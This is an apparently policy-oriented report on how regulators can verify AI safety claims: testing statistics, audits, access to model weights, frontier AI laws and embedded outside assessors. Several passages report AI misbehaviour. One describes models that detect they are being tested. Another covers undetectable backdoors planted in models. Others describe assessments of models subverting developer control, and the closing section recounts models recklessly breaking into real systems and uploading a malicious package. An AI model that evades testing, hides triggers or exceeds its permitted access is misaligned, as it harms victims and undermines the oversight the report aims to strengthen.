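By 11 February, Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD), federal prosecutors and the national consumer authority had concluded that X's response was insufficient. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026), X had given no evidence that its measures worked, and preliminary tests suggested that Grok was still producing sexualised images of minors and of adults who had not consented. The ANPD and the consumer authority ordered X to prevent this in every version of Grok and to document the results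 within five business days. The prosecutors demanded monthly figures on removed content and suspended accounts. Ten days earlier, Indonesia had restored access to Grok based on a letter.

Outside tests miss any failure that the testers don't think to look for. Some tests are also illegal. In many countries, making a sexual image of a child is a crime even as a test, which is why the British government proposed an exemption for authorised testers in November 2025.

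### How many requests are enough

Because a chatbot's answers vary, the share of failures in a test is only an estimate of the true rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share of requests that failed, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96.

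The figures from the January tests in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) give these intervals:

| Round | Sexualised images | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 45 of 55 | 82% | 70–90% |
| 27–28 January | 29 of 43 | 67% | 53–80% |

The intervals overlap, but the proper test is to compare the two rates directly:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)) = 0.144 / 0.088 ≈ 1.64,

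where p is now the rate in both rounds together, 74 of 98. The p-value is about 0.10. This means that if nothing about Grok had changed, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. The true change could be anything from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3. So the drop does not establish that xAI fixed anything.

The reporters would have needed about 130 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%. Much smaller tests can detect a fix that works well. If Grok had begun to refuse nine requests in ten, the reporters would have expected about four images from their 43 requests, but they got 29.

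These calculations treat the requests as an independent random sample, but the reporters wrote them for the test. One reporter in London got a picture and then asked for a more extreme one in the same conversation, according to the Irish Examiner. If the totals include follow-ups like this, the intervals are too narrow, because a chatbot that has complied once may be more likely to comply again.

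A regulator can get stronger evidence from the same number of requests by sending identical ones before and after a fix. Suppose that Grok grants 70 of 100 requests before the fix and 60 after it. If the two sets of requests are different, the p-value is about 0.14. If they are identical, the regulator can focus on the requests whose outcome changed. Suppose that 12 went from an image to a refusal and 2 went the other way. If Grok were no more or less likely to refuse after the fix, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time.

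**No failures at all.** Once a company has repaired its service, the regulator may see no failures, and then it needs to know how much that proves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent requests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

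p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, a regulator needs about 300 clean requests to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. At a rate just below 0.1%, a service that receives a million such requests could produce nearly a thousand of the images.

The rule also helps people who ask a chatbot about themselves. To be confident that a false accusation appears in fewer than 2% of answers, someone needs about 150 answers without one, and hardly anybody will ask that many times.

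Demanding a perfect score is harsh on a company whose service is good but not flawless. A service that fails once in 200 requests is well within a 1% limit, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 requests without a failure. The regulator can allow a few failures if it sends more requests:

| Failures the regulator sees | Upper limit on the true rate | Requests needed to show a rate below 1% |
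|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 |

At such low rates, mistakes in marking can matter more than chance. If a service fails 1% of the time and the marker wrongly marks 2% of the good answers as failures, the measured rate will be about 3%. A second marker should therefore check every answer the first marks as a failure.

### Unannounced repeats and the Volkswagen case

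A company that knows when a test will take place can prepare for it. The Reuters reporters ran their second round of tests five days after first asking X and xAI for comment, so the companies had some warning, but the results suggest they made little use of it.

American regulators approved Volkswagen's diesel cars based on laboratory tests, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their report, published in May 2014, showed that two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed. The company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled cars for a repair that was supposed to solve the problem.

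Regulators in California then retested the repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the recall had achieved little. Volkswagen confessed only once it was clear that regulators would not approve its new diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice describing how the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

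Volkswagen's recall is the most useful part of this story for AI regulators. The company had offered a technical fix, and a regulator that accepted its word would have closed the case. California showed that the fix didn't work by testing again under conditions the company had not chosen. It could also refuse to certify Volkswagen's new diesel models.

A chatbot provider can recognise a tester by the account, the network address or a stream of similar questions, and some models can identify a conversation as a likely test without the provider's help. A regulator could therefore test from an ordinary account on an ordinary phone, wording requests as users would. It could also test from official accounts and compare the answers. If the official accounts get markedly better ones, the company may be treating testers differently.

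Repeat tests also catch fixes that lapse. A company may loosen a filter because it blocks too many harmless requests, or lose it when a new model comes out. Suppose a filter is off one day in ten. A test on a single day has a 90% chance of missing this, while tests on twelve random days over a year have a 72% chance of catching it. But more testing brings more false alarms. If each of twelve monthly tests has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a change, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 46%. The regulator should therefore set a stricter threshold for each test, or test again the day after a first alarm.

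### China's question sets

China has gone furthest in writing output tests into its rules. Its national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), in force since 1 November 2025, describes how to assess a chatbot that serves the public.

The assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk, and must update it at least once a month. People mark the answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and software marks a random draw of the same size. In each case, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. A separate test uses at least 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from passing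 by making its chatbot refuse nearly everything.

Luck can affect whether a chatbot passes. One that refuses exactly 285 of 300 questions meets a 95% threshold, but its true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 92% to 97%.

Regulators also test models directly by asking them questions. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, citing a Financial Times report, describes how the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, made companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba submit their models. Many of its questions concerned politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. It also examined training data and safety processes.

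This is verification in the full sense, but much of it serves censorship. The standard's list of risks begins with incitement to subvert state power, though it also includes risks that would be familiar to a European regulator, such as discrimination, defamation and breaches of privacy. Regulators can test whether a chatbot's outputs meet a bad rule as easily as a good one.

The Chinese standard requires companies to use technical measures to reduce hallucinations, but sets no general limit on the error rate. The assessor only reads the company's technical documents to see whether such measures exist. Gross factual errors count towards the 90% limit mainly for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, counselling and finance. DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so it had already worked on numerical limits for chatbot answers when it gave the AGCM a promise that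 contained none.

A "cottage industry" of agencies now helps companies train chatbots to pass the exam, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. The exam works as intended if this training teaches a chatbot to handle a whole subject as the regulator wants, but the score will overstate the change if the chatbot learns only the style of the questions. The monthly updates help prevent this if the new questions differ enough from the old ones. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter parts are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete.

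### Accounts posing as minors

Testing a service for teenagers requires an account that the service treats as a teenager's. In a December 2026 study, the Center for Countering Digital Hate set up ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds, and one account received a zero-calorie meal plan. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the share of harmful answers rose to 82% when researchers disguised risky requests, and that alerts to parents varied across four countries.

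The 82% measures how well the safeguards resist a user who is trying to get round them. Some teenagers do try, but a regulator also needs the rate for plain requests, and should report the two separately. It could reasonably hold a company to a much lower failure rate on plain requests than on disguised ones.

Companies already test one another's chatbots with fake accounts. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that contractors for Meta posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. A regulator could do the same with adult staff, so no child has to see the answers. It may need legal authority to use false identities. Some of its accounts should give a false adult birth date, since many teenagers sign up that way.

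Such tests are hard to make realistic when a service infers age from behaviour. A week-old account run by an official during office hours gives ChatGPT's age prediction little data, or misleading data. To assess the prediction fairly, the regulator would have to convincingly imitate a teenager's use of the service for months, or ask the company for its error rates.

Testing the sign-up process is much easier, and testers can use a company's own description to decide what to try. In its 2023 letter to the Garante, Luka said that Replika's 24-hour waiting period relied on recognising the minor's account details and on a cookie, a small file saved in the browser. A tester could check this in about five minutes by signing up again with a different email address in a different browser.

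### Company logs and internal test results

Regulators can test a service from outside to see what it can produce, but only the company's logs can show them how often real users receive such output. A regulator with the power to demand information can obtain those logs, and data protection authorities have that power under Article 58 of the GDPR. The Garante used it in April 2023, while Replika was still blocked, to ask Luka how the chatbot worked, what data it used and how it had checked users' ages.

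The regulator should choose the sample itself, because 500 conversations picked by the company would prove little. It could order the company to preserve its logs for a certain month, and only then name the last two digits of the conversation numbers it wants, which gives a random sample of about 1%. The conversations contain private matters, so the regulator also needs a way to remove names and a rule on who may read them. Logs miss anything the company doesn't record, and they describe the past, so they can't show that a new fix will work.

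A company can easily hand over its internal test results, but a regulator needs more than a summary. In a separate case about training data, X had told the ANPD that its safety team rated the overall safety risks of Grok's use of personal data as minimal. The ANPD compared this rating with the mass production of sexualised images and concluded that X might be underestimating the risks. X's description of its safeguards also covered only text, because Grok did not yet make video or audio when the ANPD asked. A regulator should ask for the tests behind a rating like this, including those the system failed, and for the date and model version of each.

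Sometimes a company has never tested its system. In December 2023 the FTC brought such a case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the complaint, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before using it, ask its suppliers whether they had tested it, or track false matches afterwards. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed customers, searched them or called the police. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Legal Dive reports that employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

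A shopper could not have tested this system from outside, because it sent its alerts only to staff. But the company's records showed that the system had flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the United States, so many of those matches had to be wrong, and a regulator could tell this without a list of correct matches. A regulator can look for impossible results like these in a log before doing any expensive testing.

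Besides requiring notice, the settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Before using such a system after the ban, the company would have to assess it, including its accuracy and likely errors. National Law Review's *FTC Settlement with Rite Aid Mandates AI System Assessment* reports about 40 technical requirements. Rite Aid would also have to test the system regularly, monitor whether it harmed people of a particular race or sex more than others, and stop using it if the company could not control the risks.

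But the company would do most of this testing itself. The order's independent assessor reviews Rite Aid's data security programme, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), and the company certifies its own compliance every year. The FTC would have received far more evidence than Indonesia got from X, but still mostly from the company. Rite Aid, which disputed the allegations, had stopped using the technology in 2020. It closed its last shops in 2025, before the ban ended, so nobody has seen how well the testing rules would have worked.

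### Training data records

Only the company's records show whether it has honoured people's objections to training. China's standard includes a method for checking such records. The assessor samples at least 1,000 items from the data the company collected itself and looks for a record of where and when it got each one. The assessor then checks another 100 items for material that someone had expressly forbidden the company to collect. In a separate manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96% must contain no illegal or harmful content.

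Random samples are good at measuring common problems but nearly useless for finding one person. If 500 pages out of five billion mention somebody who has objected, a sample of 4,000 pages has about a 0.04% chance of including even one of them. The regulator would have to search the data for that person. It could recruit twenty volunteers with unusual names, have them send objections, and ask the company to search for their names before and after it filters the data. A fall from 500 pages to 30 would show that the objection form works fairly well but misses 6% of the pages.

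The search covers only the spellings and nicknames the regulator thinks of, and the regulator has to make sure the company searches the same files it will use for training. The result also doesn't prove that the model has no information about a volunteer, since the model may infer facts from the remaining data. The regulator therefore has to test the model with questions about the volunteers as well.

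### Access to the weights

A regulator could cheaply check whether a company has changed its model's weights without receiving a copy of them. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file, and almost any change to the file gives a different code. If the company supplies the model's hash on the day the case opens and again after the fix, the regulator can compare the two to see whether the model changed. An official would have to watch the company compute the hashes on the machines that run the service, because otherwise the regulator would be relying on the company's word. The hashes wouldn't show whether a change improved the model or whether the company had added a separate filter.

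Full access to a model allows much stronger tests, as Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Testers with the weights can calculate which changes to an input make a bad answer more likely and follow them step by step, while outsiders have to guess which inputs might make the model fail. Testers with the weights can also train the model a little further to see whether a suppressed ability returns, as researchers do when they test unlearning. Casper, Ezell and colleagues suggest that a company can let auditors run such tests through a secure connection or on its premises, so that the weights never leave its control.

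Regulators also have a mathematical reason not to rely on outside tests when a company might be hiding something. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the person who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can give it a secret trigger using digital signatures, the codes that let software confirm who sent a message. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

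If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, a tester limited to queries could not, in any realistic amount of time, find an input on which the altered model and the original differ, so comparing the two copies' outputs would not reveal the change. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, for some simple kinds of model, even a tester with the weights and the training data could not find the trigger.

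This result concerns what a malicious developer could do, and nobody suspects DeepSeek of planting a secret key that triggers its wrong answers. The result matters when a company claims that something is absent from its model, because even access to the weights isn't always enough to verify the claim. China's standard requires companies to inspect their models regularly for such triggers, but the assessor checks this by reading the inspection records.

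The law is less clear on access to a model's weights than on access to logs. Data protection authorities in the EU can demand access to a company's premises and data processing equipment, which could plausibly include the machines that hold a model. But few authorities have staff who could learn much from the weights, and a company would probably challenge the demand in court.

### Resident inspectors

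Resident inspectors are officials stationed permanently at a company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally has at least two at each operating nuclear power plant. They can attend meetings, see what happens between tests, and notice if the staff assigned to review a safeguard never do. An inspector at Snap could have told the ICO what managers decided in February 2023 about the risk to children, so the ICO would not have needed a witness statement.

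Permanent inspection is expensive, and inspectors depend on the people they work beside. They may also find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. Permanent inspection seems worth its cost where one failure could be disastrous and the evidence is inside the company. For a chatbot that gets legal questions wrong, the regulator will learn more from a few weeks of outside testing.

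### A model order for a chatbot that invents answers

A promise to reduce hallucinations that the AGCM could have checked might have looked like this:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Baseline | On the day the case opens, the regulator saves the answers to 1,000 questions in Italian. 300 are wrong. |
| Question set | 2,000 real questions on health, law and money, with answers agreed by experts. A random half serves for the baseline and the other half stays secret. |
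| Target | A true error rate below 15%, which the company proves by getting no more than 130 of the 1,000 secret questions wrong |
| Limit on refusals | The chatbot declines no more than 5% of the questions |
| Retest | 120 days after the decision, then twice more within a year without notice |
| Consequence | The regulator publishes each result, and reopens the case if the company misses the target |

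The baseline error rate is 30%, with an interval of about 27% to 33%. This rate depends on the questions. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases, and easier questions would have given a lower rate. A regulator should therefore compare the chatbot's score only with its own earlier score or a rival's score on the same questions.

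Half the questions need to stay secret because the company can read the baseline questions in its own logs and train the chatbot on them. Since the split is random, the two halves are equally hard apart from chance. At the retest, the regulator can also ask 200 of the old questions again. If the chatbot does far better on those than on the secret ones, the company has probably taught it the answers.

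The pass mark is 130 rather than 150 to make passing by luck unlikely. A chatbot whose true error rate is exactly 15% would have about a 4% chance of passing. One with a true rate of 12% would pass about 85% of the time, so the company has a reason to get its error rate well below the target. After the first test, the regulator needs a new set of secret questions from the same sources for each unannounced test.

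The limit on refusals works like the one in China's standard, but 5% may be too strict for medical questions. The regulator could allow more refusals for those questions and require the chatbot to say where to find help.

Two people should mark each answer without knowing whether the chatbot gave it before or after the fix. If each person takes three minutes per answer, one round takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of work for one person. Writing the questions and agreeing on the answers would take longer, but the regulator could reuse most of them for Mistral, NOVA AI and Use AI, and so compare their error rates.

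Choosing the target is the hardest part. Nothing in the law makes 15% acceptable, and a company can fairly reply that it doesn't know how to reach that rate. The regulator could look at what the best competitor achieves on the same questions, or ask the company to propose a figure and publish it. A company that has told the regulator its methods significantly reduce hallucinations should be able to propose one.

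The AGCM could not have imposed such a target in a case about missing information. But a company in a commitment procedure writes its own promises, and the authority can refuse to close the case until they are specific enough. Data protection authorities can act more directly, because the GDPR allows them to order a company to comply in a specified way by a specified date. The Garante used this power for its six conditions on Replika. A GDPR order about accuracy would have to concern personal data, so the test questions would be about people. The regulator could ask the chatbot about each of 3,000 people who have no criminal record. If it accused none of them of a crime, the rate of such accusations for people like them would be below about 0.1%.

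## How frontier AI laws treat safety claims

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, claim, for example, that a model won't help someone build a biological weapon or won't escape the company's control. These claims are much harder to check than the accuracy of DeepSeek's legal answers, which anyone can test by asking it a thousand legal questions and counting the mistakes.

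Four laws deal with safety claims. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

### Documents, incident reports and outside tests

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
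|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of risks from internal use | The same framework and report, plus a disclosure statement | Safety framework, transparency report | Technical documentation; under the code of practice, a safety framework and a report on each model |
| Reports after the event | Critical incidents within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Serious incidents; under the code, within 2 to 15 days |
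| Tests or audits by someone else | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions; evaluation by the Commission |
| What the authority can inspect | What the company sends | What the company sends, and whatever new rules add | Also the audit report | Documents on request, the model, its source code |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

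*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out their own rules for testing and limiting dangerous capabilities. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but the company chooses the thresholds for that decision. It must also describe its approach to outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require it to use any.

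The company publishes a transparency report summarising its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. It can remove trade secrets and security details from published documents if it keeps the full versions for five years. The law has no procedure for the state to request those full versions and gives it no power to inspect a company or test a model. The attorney general would have to sue or use general investigative powers to see more.

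Legislators chose this approach deliberately after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California Assembly analysis calls that bill's successor "very light-touch".

New York also dropped an audit requirement from its frontier AI law within a few months. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a yearly audit by an independent third party. It also gave the state's homeland security division and the attorney general access to unredacted safety protocols. Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to amend it, because she thought it imposed broad duties without enough detail. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*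 (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes its frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates pushed unsuccessfully for a third-party audit in both states.

New York kept an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. The department already examines banks and insurers, so it has more inspection experience than an emergency services office. Its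 rules will determine whether it inspects AI developers.

Illinois restored the audit requirement. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology distributor. The company must publish a redacted report within 30 days, and the report goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

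The EU's rules cover more models and give the regulator more power. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Developers must evaluate such models, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how they can do this. Companies that sign it promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their models unless, for example, they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

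Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from any developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through an API, or for the source code.

### Why the pattern could recur

Most of these duties produce documents, as the table shows. In the American states, officials have no right to rerun the tests the documents describe, and the developer decides which tests to run and which results to summarise. An official reading a safety framework in Sacramento would be in much the same position as the ICO was with Snap's DPIA, but without the ICO's legal power to demand the full text. Faced with a careful document and no evidence against it, the official would accept it.

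There are good answers to each part of this argument, though none of them disposes of it.

The Californian documents carry more legal risk than a DPIA. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Virginia has to fit its case against X into general consumer law, while California's attorney general would have a rule written for such statements. The rule exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, which is fair to developers who turn out to be wrong about a new technology.

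A breach is hard to prove. Suppose a framework promises stronger safeguards for any model that is both highly skilled at hacking and able to work alone for long periods. The company releases a model with strong hacking skills without the safeguards and argues that it can't work alone for long enough. The attorney general would have to show that it can, but the state has no right to run the necessary tests. A company can also rewrite a threshold that a model is about to cross, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A vague framework, like DeepSeek's promise about hallucinations, is harder to breach.

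Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes work. An auditor with access to internal records could find that a company skipped a test, hid a bad result or never staffed a safeguard. That would be a large improvement on New York City's hiring law, where the DCWP mostly looked at published summaries.

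But the auditor checks compliance with a framework that the company wrote. A company whose framework lists ten easy tests passes if it runs all ten. Meat inspectors who could judge only whether a plant was following its plan had the same problem. The company also hires the auditor, which gives auditors a reason not to be known as difficult. The audit requirement may not last in its present form. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that companies can comply with equivalent or stricter federal rules instead of the state's, including its audit requirement.

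The EU's evaluation power best answers the point about rerunning tests. Through an API, Commission experts could ask the model the company's own list of dangerous biology questions, compare the results with the company's report, and add questions the company hadn't thought of. No American state's frontier law gives it this power. But under Article 92, evaluation is a second step for when the documents leave the Commission unsatisfied, so officials who find them satisfactory may never run one. No such evaluation appears to be public yet.

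Employees can also give regulators safety information that the developer hasn't selected. California's SB 53 protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. SB 53's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

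### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The most direct challenge to the idea that developers choose the evidence came from two developers, and no law required it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions. The document's requirements include independence, and it says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

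*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. However, Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The first results came on 5 November and concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because AI that does most of the work of building better AI could leave people little time to notice problems. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's August publication with the private version that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up of less than a factor of two. Privately, it gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed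 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence matched the company's best estimate, so it would be hard to call it false under a law like SB 53. But readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody made this kind of comparison for Snap, whose managers' private view of the risk to children reached the ICO only through a witness statement.

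The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, disclose that the redactions existed and list the important evidence it had to leave out. Readers now have METR's judgement to rely on, where before they had only Anthropic's. That is a real gain, but nobody else can repeat the analysis, and METR describes considerable uncertainty about how to interpret what it saw. Assessments do not always need this much redaction. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit access to their best internal models, and METR had to leave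 out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

OpenAI's programme is more limited. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
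|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
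| Limits on publication | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; statements by staff need its confirmation or independent evidence | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models it uses only internally |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx says access to staff matters because they tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

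*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which restrict its use of conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that fact. The restriction matters because Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence to publish an employee's claim that a safeguard doesn't work. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but finds that it falls well short of Altman's promise. He also thinks that Goodfire's part looks like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

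Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings, including those on internal models, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while a regulator would learn only what is published.

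The assessors have also had less say over the questions than METR had at Anthropic. In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for it to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay for repairs is normal in computer security, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The narrow scope is more of a problem. By 4 December, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) had reported that the limits on access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

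*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain those limits as essential. The Philippine cybercrime agency could have given a similar account of what it asked xAI for and what it got.

These arrangements show that outsiders can closely scrutinize a frontier developer, which weakens any company's claim that it can't be done safely. But the companies can end or narrow these arrangements, as critics say OpenAI already has. By contrast, resident inspectors at a nuclear plant are there by law, and the operator doesn't edit their reports.

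### The break-ins during security tests

In summer 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems while their developers were testing the models' hacking ability. These break-ins test how much the laws would reveal about a serious failure.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to its September account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked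 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and NPR links that attack to Altman's promise of outside evaluators. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

Most of what the public knows about these incidents therefore comes from the companies whose models caused them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body with no enforcement powers, reported one further case. No regulator appears to have discovered an incident on its own. The victims could have done so, because a break-in leaves traces on their computers, and this gives companies a reason to disclose incidents before others find them. A model that secretly sabotaged its developer's safety tests would leave no such traces outside the company.

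California's law was in force throughout, but under its wording the companies probably had no duty to report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control, where either leads to death or injury. The others are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, with a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An uploaded malicious package that hurt nobody fits none of these, even though an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the dangers the law was written to prevent. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing more than the law seems to have required, but a law that depends on voluntary disclosure will work worst with the least scrupulous developer.

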